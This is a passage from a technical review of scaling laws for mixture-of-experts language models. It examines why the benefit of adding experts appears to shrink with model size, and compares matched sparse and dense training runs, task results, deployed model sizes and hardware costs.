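Clark and colleagues instead trained every model size with every number of experts, so log N and log E are uncorrelated across the grid. Collinearity still affects b but doesn't affect c in the same way, because changing the units of N changes b but not c or its uncertainty. With 54 sparse models per routing method and a typical error of 0.006 in log L, the standard error of c is roughly 0.0015 if the errors are independent. The S-BASE estimate of c, 0.008, is about five times that, which would be unlikely by chance. All three routing methods gave c the same sign.

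The two papers also tested different interactions. In the formula that reached 0.988, Liew and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of total size by the logarithm of active size. The logarithm of total size is the logarithm of active size plus that of their ratio, so this product contains the square of log active size as well as something like the 2022 term. The good fit could therefore mean only that the loss curve bends as models grow. The interaction of total size with the expert ratio is closer to the 2022 form, and it did not improve the fit. This is some evidence against c, though the largest of these models had only about 270 million active parameters and trained on a fifteenth of the tokens used in 2022. The team didn't test the most direct comparison, active size multiplied by the number of experts.

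A more serious question is whether c measures a property of experts or a feature of the 2022 formula, which has no floor on the loss. Suppose each doubling of experts always removed the same share of the loss above a floor of 1.8, close to the value in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. In the 2022 experiment, a dense model with 15 million parameters has a loss of about 3.1, of which 42% is above the floor, and the 1.3-billion model has a loss of about 2.25, of which 20% is above it. The percentage fall in total loss from each doubling would therefore halve between the two sizes, almost exactly the decline that Clark and colleagues measured. A law without a floor would need a positive c to fit that decline.

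A weakness of this calculation is that the same floor should also flatten the dense curve, halving the gain from doubling a dense model over the same range. Clark and colleagues fitted their dense models with a straight line, but six models are too few to rule out a bend, and the appropriate floor for their text is unknown. If both curves flatten together, experts would stay equivalent to roughly the same number of dense parameters, and the cutoff would disappear.

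The decline in percentage gains is therefore well established for models trained on 131 billion tokens, and c summarizes it reasonably well. Treating c as a constant of sparse models is much harder to justify, because its value depends on the formula having no floor, on the token count and on the variables chosen to represent sparsity.

The next table lists the main laws. The final column describes the benefit at the scales each team tested or, where marked, the benefit its formula implies.

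| Law | Variables | Held fixed | Largest model | Benefit of experts with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues (2022) | Active size, number of experts | 131 billion tokens, expert width | 1.3B active, about 207B total | Shrinks |
| Krajewski and colleagues (2024) | Total size, tokens, granularity | Expansion rate, peak learning rate | 3.7B total | Grows in compute saved, but a refit reverses it |
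| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Compute per token, tokens, number of experts | Eight experts, three active | 3B active | Not testable |
| Abnar and colleagues (2025) | Total size, tokens, sparsity | Training compute, at five budgets | Not comparable; budgets up to 10^21 FLOPs | Holds as reported; formula implies a smaller gap in loss and a larger compute saving |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) | Active size, tokens, number of experts | One active expert of ordinary width | 2.7B active, 5B total | Shrinks at fixed tokens; grows slowly with the best token count |
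| Tian and colleagues (2025) | Activation ratio, granularity, training compute | Compute per token, in each comparison | 28B total | Grows in compute saved |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Total size, active size, tokens, active experts, shared experts | Tokens, when comparing designs | 3.4B total in the fit, 9B in validation | Shrinks at fixed tokens (implied) |
| Liew and colleagues (2026) | Total size, number of experts, number of active experts | 9 billion tokens, granularity | About 3B total | Holds (implied) |

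## Explanations for a shrinking benefit

Any explanation of the shrinking benefit reported in 2022 has to fit two findings. When every model trains on the same number of tokens, doubling the number of experts helps a model with 1.3 billion active parameters about half as much as one with 15 million. When larger models also train on more tokens, the benefit holds steady or grows. The plausible causes are that each expert trains on too little data, that most parameters go unused on any given token, that routers assign tokens to experts poorly, or that the layers without experts limit the model's performance. A shortage of data per expert fits both findings best, although the evidence for it is indirect.

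### Too little data for each expert

Clark and colleagues sent each token to one expert per layer and kept the load roughly even, so each of E experts trained on about 1/E of the tokens. With 130 billion tokens and 512 experts, each expert trained on about 254 million tokens, while an ordinary layer trains on all 130 billion.

The 254 million figure is the same at every model size, but the experts grow with the model. The next table uses the published model dimensions to calculate how many tokens each expert parameter received. It also gives the share of active parameters in expert layers and the measured slope for S-BASE, the best of the 2022 routers.

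| Active parameters | Parameters in one expert | Tokens per expert parameter, 512 experts | Share of active parameters in expert layers | S-BASE slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 2.1M | 121 | 38% | 0.035 |
| 25M | 2.1M | 121 | 31% | 0.031 |
| 130M | 6.4M | 40 | 29% | 0.029 |
| 370M | 18.9M | 13 | 31% | 0.024 |
| 1.3B | 33.6M | 8 | 31% | 0.019 |

With a fixed amount of training data, doubling either the number of experts or their size halves the tokens per expert parameter. If the loss worsens at an increasing rate as this ratio falls, the penalty from doubling the number of experts again is greater for a large model than for a small one. A law fitted without a term for data would then have a positive coefficient on log N · log E.

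If the benefit shrinks because each expert parameter gets less data as models grow, extra training should help most when there are many experts. The decline should also disappear if training tokens increase in proportion to active parameters, because each expert parameter then gets the same amount of data at every scale. Both predictions agree with the evidence. In the 2022 test of longer training, the model with 512 experts gained more than the one without experts. In the joint scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the benefit grows with size when every model gets 20 tokens per active parameter.

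Routing also settles early, so each expert spends most of training on nearly the same part of the data, and 1/E is a fair estimate of the share of the text it is trained on. Jha and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in a fixed set at checkpoints 200 steps apart, in a model with 80 million active parameters and 64 experts. Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints was no better than chance at the start, reached 60% by step 400 and passed 95% by the end.

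The slope fell from 0.035 to 0.031 between the 15M and 25M models, even though they had identical experts and identical data per expert. The 25M model's smaller share of parameters in expert layers may account for this drop. The joint law also attributes the decline to its model-size term, not its data term. This doesn't rule out a shortage of tokens per expert parameter, because the data term doesn't depend on model size and so couldn't represent one.

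A cleaner test would vary only the data per expert. Clark and colleagues also tried sending each token to several experts, which raises the number of tokens each expert sees but adds compute to every token, so the two effects can't be separated.

### Parameters that sit idle

Extra experts may let a model store more knowledge, but they do no computation on tokens that are not routed to them. If this is what limits their benefit, inactive parameters should help less than active ones at any amount of training data, and extra experts should help most on tasks that depend on stored knowledge.

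Idle parameters are worth less than active ones, both in the effective sizes from the 2022 law and in the memory-limited comparisons of Ludziejewski and colleagues. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, two earlier studies found that extra experts speed up improvement on memorisation, while gains on complex reasoning tend to level off.

Idleness alone does not easily explain why the benefit shrinks as models grow. The explanation also requires that the active part of a larger model already holds most of what extra experts would add. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* makes a related argument, that the gains from extra compute level off sooner when it all goes into a few active experts, but offers it as motivation and doesn't measure it directly. Idleness also doesn't explain why the decline goes away when larger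 models get more data, since it applies however many tokens the models train on. It probably limits the value of a stored parameter at every scale, and the decline probably has another cause.

### Routers that choose badly

The usual router gets only an indirect signal about which expert to choose. If that signal became less adequate as models grew, the benefit of experts would shrink.

Clark and colleagues found signs that routing quality matters. Their reinforcement-learning router, RL-R, did substantially worse in large models when it sampled experts in proportion to its preferences, as is standard. The team attributed this to bad exploratory choices sending harmful updates to the rest of the network, and made the router pick its top choice instead. In a 55M model with 512 experts, a well-tuned RL-R came close to S-BASE, while a badly tuned one did worse than HASH, which assigns experts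 by a fixed rule.

Learned routing seems to help because it chooses experts anew at every layer, based on what the model has computed so far. With experts in a single layer, S-BASE and HASH reached similar losses. As experts replaced more of the feed-forward layers, S-BASE kept improving while HASH levelled off. S-BASE lost nearly all of this advantage when it had to reuse the choice from its first expert layer in all later ones. Giving HASH a different fixed assignment in each layer didn't help it.

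Problems with training routers don't explain why the benefit declines with size, because the decline is just as clear for HASH, which has no router to train. The expert slope for S-BASE is 0.004 higher than for HASH at both 15M and 1.3B parameters, so better routing raised the benefit without slowing its decline, at least across these sizes. A router much better than those of 2022 might still behave differently.

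### Layers without experts

In the main 2022 runs, attention and half of the feed-forward layers had no experts. If those parts limited the model's performance, improving the expert layers would bring smaller and smaller gains.

A growing share of dense parts in larger models can't explain the shrinking benefit over most of the range. In the table above, expert layers made up 29% to 31% of the active parameters at every size from 25M to 1.3B, while the slope fell by more than a third. The remaining dense feed-forward layers don't look like the bottleneck either, because the 2022 scaling law, which uses compute per token and total parameters, held whether experts replaced half or all of the feed-forward layers.

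A subtler version starts from the allocation study's finding that the best balance between attention and experts shifts with scale, so that a fixed design gets steadily worse. Its authors held compute per token fixed and varied r, the compute in expert layers divided by the compute in attention. The best ratio follows

r* = α · C^β, with α = 6.7 × 10^−5 · A^−1.23 and β = 0.24 · A^0.21

where A is the share of experts that are active. The paper describes C both as training compute and as compute per token, but only training compute gives plausible ratios.

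| Share of experts active | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^21 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The holistic study reached the same conclusion in a different way. It covered more than 670 models with 8 of 288 experts active, at training budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Its main variable was compute per active parameter. Attention compares each token with the others in its context, which takes computation without adding parameters, so a lower value means a smaller share of compute goes to attention. The best value fell so far as budgets grew that the team had to add more closely spaced runs at the low end of the range.

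The models of Clark and colleagues didn't follow this trend. Their feed-forward layers had 3.2 times as many parameters as their attention layers at 15M, but only 1.4 to 1.6 times as many at the larger sizes. By the standard of the 2026 studies, the larger models had too large a share of their parameters in attention layers.

This still explains the penalty poorly, because the dense baselines had the same proportions. If the allocation formula extends to dense models, where A is 1, their best ratio rises faster with compute than that of any sparse model. Fixed proportions would then handicap large dense models more than large sparse ones, and the benefit of experts would appear to grow with size.

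A slightly wrong balance between the expert layers and the rest of the model also seems to raise the loss too little to explain the shrinking benefit. In the holistic study, changing the relative width of the expert layers moved the loss by less than 0.5%, and larger models tolerated a wider range of shapes. By contrast, going from 1 to 512 experts cut the loss by about 20% at 15M parameters and 11% at 1.3B, according to the measured slopes. A very poor shape could matter more, since the holistic study notes that the loss varied by up to 8% between shapes in the dense models of Kaplan and colleagues. The allocation paper's loss formula can't be used to estimate the effect, because its printed coefficients give a loss above 13 for any model.

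### A theoretical bound

In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of a sparse model. The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent samples from a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, and that the function to learn has smoothness β, with higher values for smoother functions. It also assumes that the model's parameters are bounded, that each token uses exactly K experts, and that training finds the best-fitting model available. The router must be flexible enough to divide the surface into overlapping regions and assign experts to them. The limit applies to squared error, not the next-token loss that language models minimise.

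With the symbols used so far, and ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the bound is

error ≲ N^(−2β/d) + N/n + L · ℓ · K · (1 + ln(E/K)) / n

where N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, L the number of layers and ℓ the sequence length. The N^(−2β/d) term is the error left because the model is too small. The N/n term is the error from fitting N parameters to limited data. The last term is the price of routing, and it comes from counting all the ways to assign K of E experts to every token in every layer.

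At fixed K, adding experts raises the bound only through the routing term. Taken literally, this implies that a model should have no idle experts. But the effect is tiny. For the 1.3B model with 512 experts in 12 layers, the routing term is about 178,000/n, compared with 1.3 billion/n for the active parameters.

Experts can contribute more in a separate result on how well a sparse model could fit the target function with unlimited data. One construction assigns each of the E experts its own small region of the input surface, giving an error that falls as E^(−2β/d). Another ignores the extra experts and uses the N active parameters as an ordinary network, giving an error that falls as N^(−2β/d). The theorem takes the lower error. Real models have hundreds of experts but many millions of active parameters, so the second error is lower and the bound does not depend on the number of experts.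 According to the paper, if experts specialise in ways the bound ignores, this would probably improve the constant in front of the power law without changing the exponent.

The theory therefore doesn't predict a log N · log E term, which would make the exponent on N depend on the number of experts, E. In the theory, that exponent is 2β/d for any E. But the theory doesn't rule the term out, because an upper limit on the error is weak evidence of the loss a trained model reaches.

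The proof also has a gap because it treats the set of all sparse models as a collection of models with fixed routing, in which each position in the sequence uses the same experts for every input. A real router chooses experts according to the input, so different examples train different experts. The number of parameters to fit is then closer to the total than to the active count, so the N/n term is probably too small.

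Zoubeirou a Mayaki's theory ties the exponent for data to the exponent for model size. For the fits of Ludziejewski and colleagues, it predicts a data exponent of 0.154 for dense models and 0.135 for models with 32 experts. The fitted values are 0.197 and 0.265, so the exponent rises where the theory predicts a fall. Zoubeirou a Mayaki also trained small models. The loss rose with the routing term up to 8 experts per active expert, but beyond that extra experts lowered it. With four active experts, the loss fell from 2.73 to 2.37 when the total went from 16 to 64. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to specialisation that the worst-case analysis leaves out.

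### What happens when data repeats

If an expert's share of the text is what matters, a shortage of unique text should hurt sparse models more than dense ones. Jha and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by holding the total number of training tokens fixed and shrinking the pool of unique text, so that models trained on the same text up to 1,024 times.

The dense and sparse models had 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per active parameter. The sparse models had 8 to 256 experts per layer. Their ratio of total to active parameters reached 9.3 at 80 million active parameters, 4.8 at 200 million and 8.5 at 1 billion.

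Sparse models had lower loss than dense models of the same active size when all the text was unique and at up to 16 repetitions, but higher loss at 32. The next table gives the loss of 80M models, averaged over 11 sets of held-out text and five random seeds. The sparse model has 64 experts, four of them active, and three times as many total parameters as active ones.

| Model | Unique text | Text repeated 32 times | Change |
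|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.81 | 5.48 | +0.67 |
| Sparse | 4.46 | 6.32 | +1.86 |

Repetition hurt the sparse model 2.8 times as much as the dense model and turned its lead of 0.35 into a deficit of 0.84. The sparse model's training loss fell from 4.26 to 3.17, a sign of memorisation. Each of its experts received about 100 million tokens when the text was unique, but only about 3 million different tokens when the text was repeated 32 times.

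The damage from repetition tracked total parameters, not active ones. A dense model with 194 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as 80M sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters. Sparse models with the same total size responded alike whether they had many small experts or fewer large ones. This would be expected if the data has to determine every stored parameter, and it conflicts with the N/n term in the theoretical bound.

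The pattern held for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia text, and barely changed when models were trained on four times as many tokens. Stricter quality filtering did little to change how sparse models responded. Mixing in fresh web text weakened the effect of repeating academic papers but not of repeating code.

The losses are high, and the 80M models were probably undertrained. The paper lists batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens and a learning rate that rises for the first 2,000 steps. At that batch size, an 80M run would last only about 1,500 steps and end before the learning rate peaked. The exact size of the gap may not carry over to well-trained models, although the paper reports the same broad pattern at 1B, where the runs were long enough.

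Dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, sharply reduced the damage from heavy repetition. So did dropping the whole output of a feed-forward layer, or of a single expert, for some tokens. With strong enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. However, strong dropout raised the loss when there was little repetition, and no method matched training on unique text. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, made no measurable difference, and neither did limiting the size of updates or adding noise to the router's input.

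Jha and colleagues think the problem lies more in what the experts learn than in the router. They switched off one expert at a time in the trained models and measured the increase in loss. Training on text repeated 32 times instead of unique text made this increase 1.1 times as large in models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in models with 128, so the models depended more on individual experts. Dropout made the increase smaller. The evidence that dropout doesn't work through routing is weaker, because one passage says dropout made routing less stable and a figure caption says it made routing more stable.

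Overfitting can't explain the 2022 penalty, since Clark and colleagues saw none even in their largest models. The exception to that penalty is that sparse models keep their advantage at scale when larger models are trained on more tokens, and the new experiments indicate that those extra tokens have to be mostly new text. If developers have to repeat their data many times, having many idle parameters becomes a disadvantage unless they can control the overfitting.

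## Large matched runs, task results and models in use

The laws described so far rest on formulas fitted to many runs, and the choice of formula can determine whether experts seem to lose value with scale. A simpler method is a matched comparison, in which a team trains a sparse and a dense model under the same conditions and sees which does better. DeepMind's researchers did this in 2022 with one model of 7 billion active parameters. Each pair tests only one scale, so it can show that experts help there but not whether they help less as models grow.

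### Ling-mini-beta against a dense model

Tian and colleagues built Ling-mini-beta to test their law's prediction of a sevenfold saving in compute. Only 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters are active for each token, because a token uses 12 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, plus one shared expert. The team trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, and chose the learning rate separately for each model.

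The dense model improved faster at first, but over the last 100 billion tokens the two losses differed by about 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which model finished ahead. Its introduction reports a lower loss for the sparse model, but its account of training describes the sparse model as nearly matching the dense one. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a loss gap of 0.01 at this size corresponds to about 17% of a dense model's parameters. Ling-mini-beta is therefore equivalent to a dense model with between 5 and 7 billion parameters.

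The compute ratio of "over 7x" is the ratio of active parameters, 6.11 to 0.855. It leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which adds no parameters and makes up a larger share of the smaller model's total. The count that Abnar and colleagues use includes this compute and would still show a large saving, with a ratio of about 6.4 for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 5.2 for sequences of 8,192, the longest that both models support.

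It also slightly exceeds the limit set by the 2022 law. Under that law, a model with 0.855 billion active parameters and the best of the 2022 routers can perform no better than a dense model with about 5 billion parameters, however many experts it has. But the law describes models with full-width experts trained on 130 billion tokens. Ling-mini-beta had much narrower experts and nearly eight times as many training tokens, and one pair of models isn't enough to separate the effects of these two differences.

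The sparse model scored slightly higher in every group of tests.

| Task group | Tests | Dense, 6.1B | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Professional knowledge | 6 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Language understanding | 2 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 8 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| All tests | 34 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

Ling-mini-beta outscored the dense model on 25 of the 34 tests, and two of the gaps were large. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, it scored 51.8 against 35.4. The programming result is doubtful because both models scored higher on HumanEval-Plus than on HumanEval, which grades the same problems less strictly. The two tests probably used different settings. Without HumanEval-Plus, Ling-mini-beta's average lead falls from 1.5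 points to about 1.

Tian and colleagues cite an older pair of models with a smaller saving in active parameters. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, or 2.5 times as many as DeepSeekMoE activates. DeepSeekMoE has a total-to-active ratio of about 6, against 20 for Ling-mini-beta, which probably explains part of the difference.

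### Equal total parameters and equal compute

Ling-mini-beta stores almost three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, use a harder test, in which both models have the same total parameters and the same training compute. Because the sparse model has fewer active parameters, it is trained on more tokens with that compute.

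The team first tuned the design of the sparse models and then trained models of about 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured bits per character, where lower is better, as with loss. The table gives the results for the largest size. Its compute figures cover only the forward pass, so full training takes about three times as much compute.

| Model, about 6.5B total | Share active | Training tokens | Compute (10^21 FLOPs) | Bits per character |
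|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 9% | 605B | 2.86 | 0.4665 |
| Sparse | 20% | 316B | 2.86 | 0.4543 |
| Sparse | 53% | 130B | 2.86 | 0.4670 |
| Dense | 100% | 68B | 2.86 | 0.4736 |
| Dense | 100% | 130B | 5.45 | 0.4594 |
| Sparse | 20% | 130B | 1.17 | 0.4703 |

The sparse model with 20% of its parameters active beat both the dense model with the same compute and the one with 1.9 times as much. The advantage was smaller at 2 billion parameters. The best sparse model of that size beat the equal-compute dense model by 0.0064, compared with 0.0193 at the larger size, and lost by 0.0049 to a dense model with 1.8 times the compute.

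This result may not mean that the benefit grows with size. The larger dense baseline was trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on 30, and an undertrained baseline is easier to beat. The paper's appendix puts every dense baseline at 20 or more, but its own figures contradict this. A smaller dense model trained on more tokens might have done better with the same compute, but the comparison excludes it by requiring models of equal total size.

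The order reverses when every model trains on 130 billion tokens. The dense model's 0.4594 beats the best sparse result of 0.4664, but the dense model used about twice as much compute as that sparse model. A sparse model of the same total size therefore does better than the dense model only when it trains on more text.

Li and colleagues found that an active share of about 20% was best at all three model sizes. They see this as contradicting Abnar and colleagues, who found that larger models should be sparser, but the two results may be compatible. In Abnar's fits, the best sparsity rises with model size but falls as the compute budget grows. Li's team raised the budget in proportion to model size, using a little over 4 × 10^11 FLOPs per parameter each time, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

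Because the sparse model's extra tokens might make the comparison unequal, the team also trained it on only the 68 billion tokens that the dense model saw, repeated about 4.6 times. Its result worsened from 0.4543 to 0.4590 but stayed well ahead of the dense model's 0.4736. This agrees with the repetition experiments of Jha and colleagues, in which sparse models kept their lead at up to 16 repetitions.

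The repetition hurt task scores more. The sparse model's MMLU score dropped from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. On 12 of 16 benchmarks, the sparse model trained on unique text beat the dense model with 1.9 times the compute. The sparse model trained on repeated text beat that dense model on only 4. The paper's text nevertheless ranks the repeated-text model first after fine-tuning, which these scores don't support. All the models scored low on most of the tests, so small differences between them mean little.

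### A small test of both kinds of matching

In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) matched active and total parameters in one experiment on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The sparse model had four experts per layer and used two for each token. Wael trained each model three times with different random seeds on about 426 million tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Validation loss |
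|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, matched on active size | 14.89M | 14.89M | 1.655 |
| Sparse | 21.06M | 14.77M | 1.579 |
| Dense, matched on total size | 21.06M | 21.06M | 1.561 |

The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.003 for every model, and the models finished in the same order with all three seeds, so both gaps are real. The sparse model made up 81% of the difference between the smaller dense model and the larger one, so it performed as well as a dense model with about 20 million parameters. Its lead over the smaller dense model grew during training, and its deficit against the larger one shrank.

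The models' active sizes are matched less closely than they appear to be. The embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, holds more than half of the parameters in each of these tiny dense models. Outside that table, the sparse model has about 7.1 million active parameters and the smaller dense model has 5.3 million, so some of the sparse model's lead probably comes from its larger active layers. Wael also had trouble with routing. When he sent each token to one expert without a load-balancing penalty, most layers soon sent nearly every token to the same expert.

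### Narrow experts at 56 billion parameters

The largest controlled comparison here has no dense model. In *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025) tested whether narrow experts still help at sizes closer to those of commercial models. They trained four sparse models with 55.8 billion total parameters on 300 billion tokens, in two pairs that each compared ordinary experts with narrow ones. The narrow experts were an eighth of the ordinary width, and each token used eight times as many of them, so compute was the same within each pair.

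| Experts used per token | Active parameters | Validation loss | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8, ordinary width | 10.7B | 1.811 | 57.3 |
| 8 of 64, narrow | 10.7B | 1.779 | 59.0 |
| 2 of 8, ordinary width | 17.1B | 1.780 | 58.8 |
| 16 of 64, narrow | 17.1B | 1.757 | 60.5 |

In each pair, narrow experts lowered the loss and raised the score on 10 of the 11 benchmarks. The narrow model with 10.7 billion active parameters, 37% fewer than the ordinary model's 17.1 billion, reached the same loss.

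The gain also grew with training length. In models with 11 billion total parameters, the narrow version of the one-expert design reached the ordinary version's final loss with 22% fewer steps in a run of 25 billion tokens, 28% fewer at 50 billion and 34% fewer at 100 billion. Part of this increase may occur because loss falls more slowly late in a long run, so a fixed gap in loss corresponds to more steps.

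These models have about eight to thirteen times the active parameters of the largest model in the main 2022 experiment, which used only full-width experts. The result strengthens the case that the 2022 design was not the best available for large models. However, all four models have the same total size and about the same number of stored expert parameters, so they give no evidence on whether extra idle parameters help less as the active part grows.

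### Whether loss predicts task results

The scaling laws all predict loss, not performance on the tasks people use models for. If sparse and dense models with the same loss differed systematically on tasks, a given efficiency leverage would overstate or understate the practical benefit. The 2022 study found an early sign of this problem, since the same sparse model was worth nearly twice as many dense parameters on The Pile as on LAMBADA. It also cited earlier work in which experts helped more on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than on the language tests Winogrande and ReCoRD.

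Abnar and colleagues plotted task error against pretraining loss for models of different sparsity. At equal loss, models made about the same number of errors on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge regardless of sparsity, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The team suspected that reading comprehension depends on computation per token, which is lower in sparse models, but did not test this. In a thesis, Ludziejewski found that dense models did better than sparse ones at equal loss on HellaSwag, where Abnar's team found no such difference.

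If computation per token is the limit, longer answers should help. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using existing dense models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a sparse model with 2.7 billion active parameters. They controlled answer length by showing each model ten worked examples of a chosen length. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with answer length, and the sparse model gained more per extra word than expected of a dense model with the same active size. But larger dense models gained more per word than smaller ones, so the result may only mean that the sparse model is stronger than its active size suggests. The test also included only one sparse model.

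A related worry is that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues reported that adding experts kept improving memorisation while reasoning levelled off. According to Abnar and colleagues' summary, sparse models fell behind dense ones of the same total size on tasks that need complex reasoning.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained sparse models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and code. When they added experts and kept everything else fixed, the pretraining loss fell steadily, and results improved on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Results on GSM8K and a harder variant improved up to a point and then got worse, even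 though the pretraining loss was still falling.

Two quantities tracked the maths results better than loss alone:

- Active compute. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token did better at maths. Models with more active parameters reached a lower pretraining loss before their maths results began to worsen, and at the largest active sizes denser models beat sparser ones.
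- Training tokens per total parameter. Maths results peaked at about 20, while memory tasks kept improving as the figure fell.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 125 billion tokens are enough for about 6 billion total parameters. Each expert added beyond that size leaves less text per parameter. A shortage of data per expert, the best explanation for the shrinking benefit in loss, therefore also fits the maths results, although the harm appears sooner there. Nakamura and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after pretraining and extra compute at answer time did not change the pattern. Adding experts to a model with too little data and relying on these later steps to repair its reasoning is therefore a poor plan.

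The study used one peak learning rate for every model size. The team found that changing the learning rate or the starting weights could open a similar gap between loss and task results, so sparsity is not the only possible cause of such gaps. Better tuning may change the point at which maths results start to get worse.

The matched runs support the idea that data per stored parameter matters. Ling-mini-beta had 57 training tokens per total parameter, well above 20, and beat its dense counterpart on mathematics overall, though it scored slightly lower on GSM8K (58.0 against 59.2). The best 7B sparse model of Li and colleagues had 48 tokens per parameter and scored 15.5 on GSM8K, against 13.3 for the dense model with 1.9 times the compute. The same design scored 11.2 when trained on repeated text with only about 10 unique tokens per parameter. In the same study, models with less than 20% of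 their parameters active overtook dense models on knowledge after fine-tuning but stayed well behind on mathematics.

Loss is thus a reasonable guide when a sparse model has plenty of text for all its parameters, but a poor one when a team adds experts while keeping the amount of text fixed, as in the 2022 experiments.

### What models in use can show

Nakamura and colleagues describe sparse designs as standard in leading systems and name Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. The next table gives the sizes of some recent models. The Mistral figures come from Franzen, and the rest come from the developers.

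| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235B | 22B | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1,000B | 32B | 31 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 355B | 32B | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | 23 |
| Large 4 | Mistral | 1,000B | 49B | 20 |
| Mellum2 | JetBrains | 12B | 2.5B | 5 |

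All but the smallest of these models activate less than 10% of their parameters, well below the 20% that Li and colleagues found best. This may be because Li's team fixed the total size, whereas a developer with more memory can add experts while keeping the number of active parameters the same.

These models also train on far more text than the models of 2022. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens for V3, or about 400 per active parameter and 22 per stored parameter. Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, or about 480 per active parameter and 15 per stored parameter. The largest model in the 2022 grid had about 100 tokens per active parameter and 0.6 per stored parameter. By the standard of Nakamura and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 is close to the best number of tokens per stored parameter for maths, and Kimi K2 is a little below it.

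The adoption of sparse expert models is good evidence that they are worth using at these sizes and budgets. Each of these developers could have trained a dense model with the same number of active parameters using roughly the same compute, but chose to store ten or twenty times as many parameters. Several of them compete with one another and can run their own tests, so a design that made models worse would probably not have spread so widely.

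This is consistent with the 2022 law, which also predicts a benefit from experts for every model in the table. All of them have fewer than 50 billion active parameters, and the lowest cutoff the 2022 paper published is 83 billion. A developer would therefore choose experts under either law. The laws disagree about the size of the benefit. At 10 billion active parameters, 64 experts roughly double the effective size under the 2022 law, even with the best of its routers, while the law of Tian and colleagues gives a saving of around sevenfold for sparser designs at large budgets.

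Measuring how the benefit changes with scale requires dense counterparts at several sizes, trained on the same data, and developers rarely publish even one. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 times the compute per token of Mistral's model, so nobody is likely to train one for comparison. Comparing models from different developers doesn't help much, because they differ in data, tuning and post-training.

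Total parameters in the table reach a trillion, while active parameters stay below 50 billion. This could be because experts lose their value in larger models, but developers would also keep active sizes small if customers wanted cheap and fast answers.

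## Hardware costs and forecasts based on parameter counts

The savings described so far count only arithmetic. A sparse model that needs a seventh of a dense model's FLOPs won't usually train in a seventh of the time, because its idle experts take up memory and its chips spend time exchanging tokens. Abnar and colleagues left memory use and communication time out of their calculations and warned that both could grow with sparsity. Forecasters who start from a parameter count or a hardware budget face a related problem, because they have to decide how much weight to give the idle parameters.

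### What a FLOP count leaves out

Memory is the most obvious hardware requirement. At one byte each, the trillion parameters of Mistral's Large 4 take up 1,000 GB. Storing them requires about six of the Nvidia B200 chips that Sarkar and colleagues used at Amazon, which have 179 GB of usable memory each. The 49 billion parameters active for any one token would fit on a single chip. Training takes far more memory, about 14 bytes per parameter in total, because the usual optimiser also keeps a high-precision copy and two running averages for each parameter.

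When no single chip can hold all of a layer's experts, each token also has to travel to the chips that store its experts, and the results have to travel back. In the Amazon tests, spreading experts over more chips helped within a single eight-chip server but hurt across servers, where connections are slower.

The third cost arises because routing breaks one large matrix multiplication into many small ones, which chips run less efficiently. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens in a layer with 96 experts and two experts per token, the average expert receives only 171 tokens. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating these small multiplications as a single large one can overstate a chip's efficiency by up to ten times.

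### A scaling law with a hardware budget

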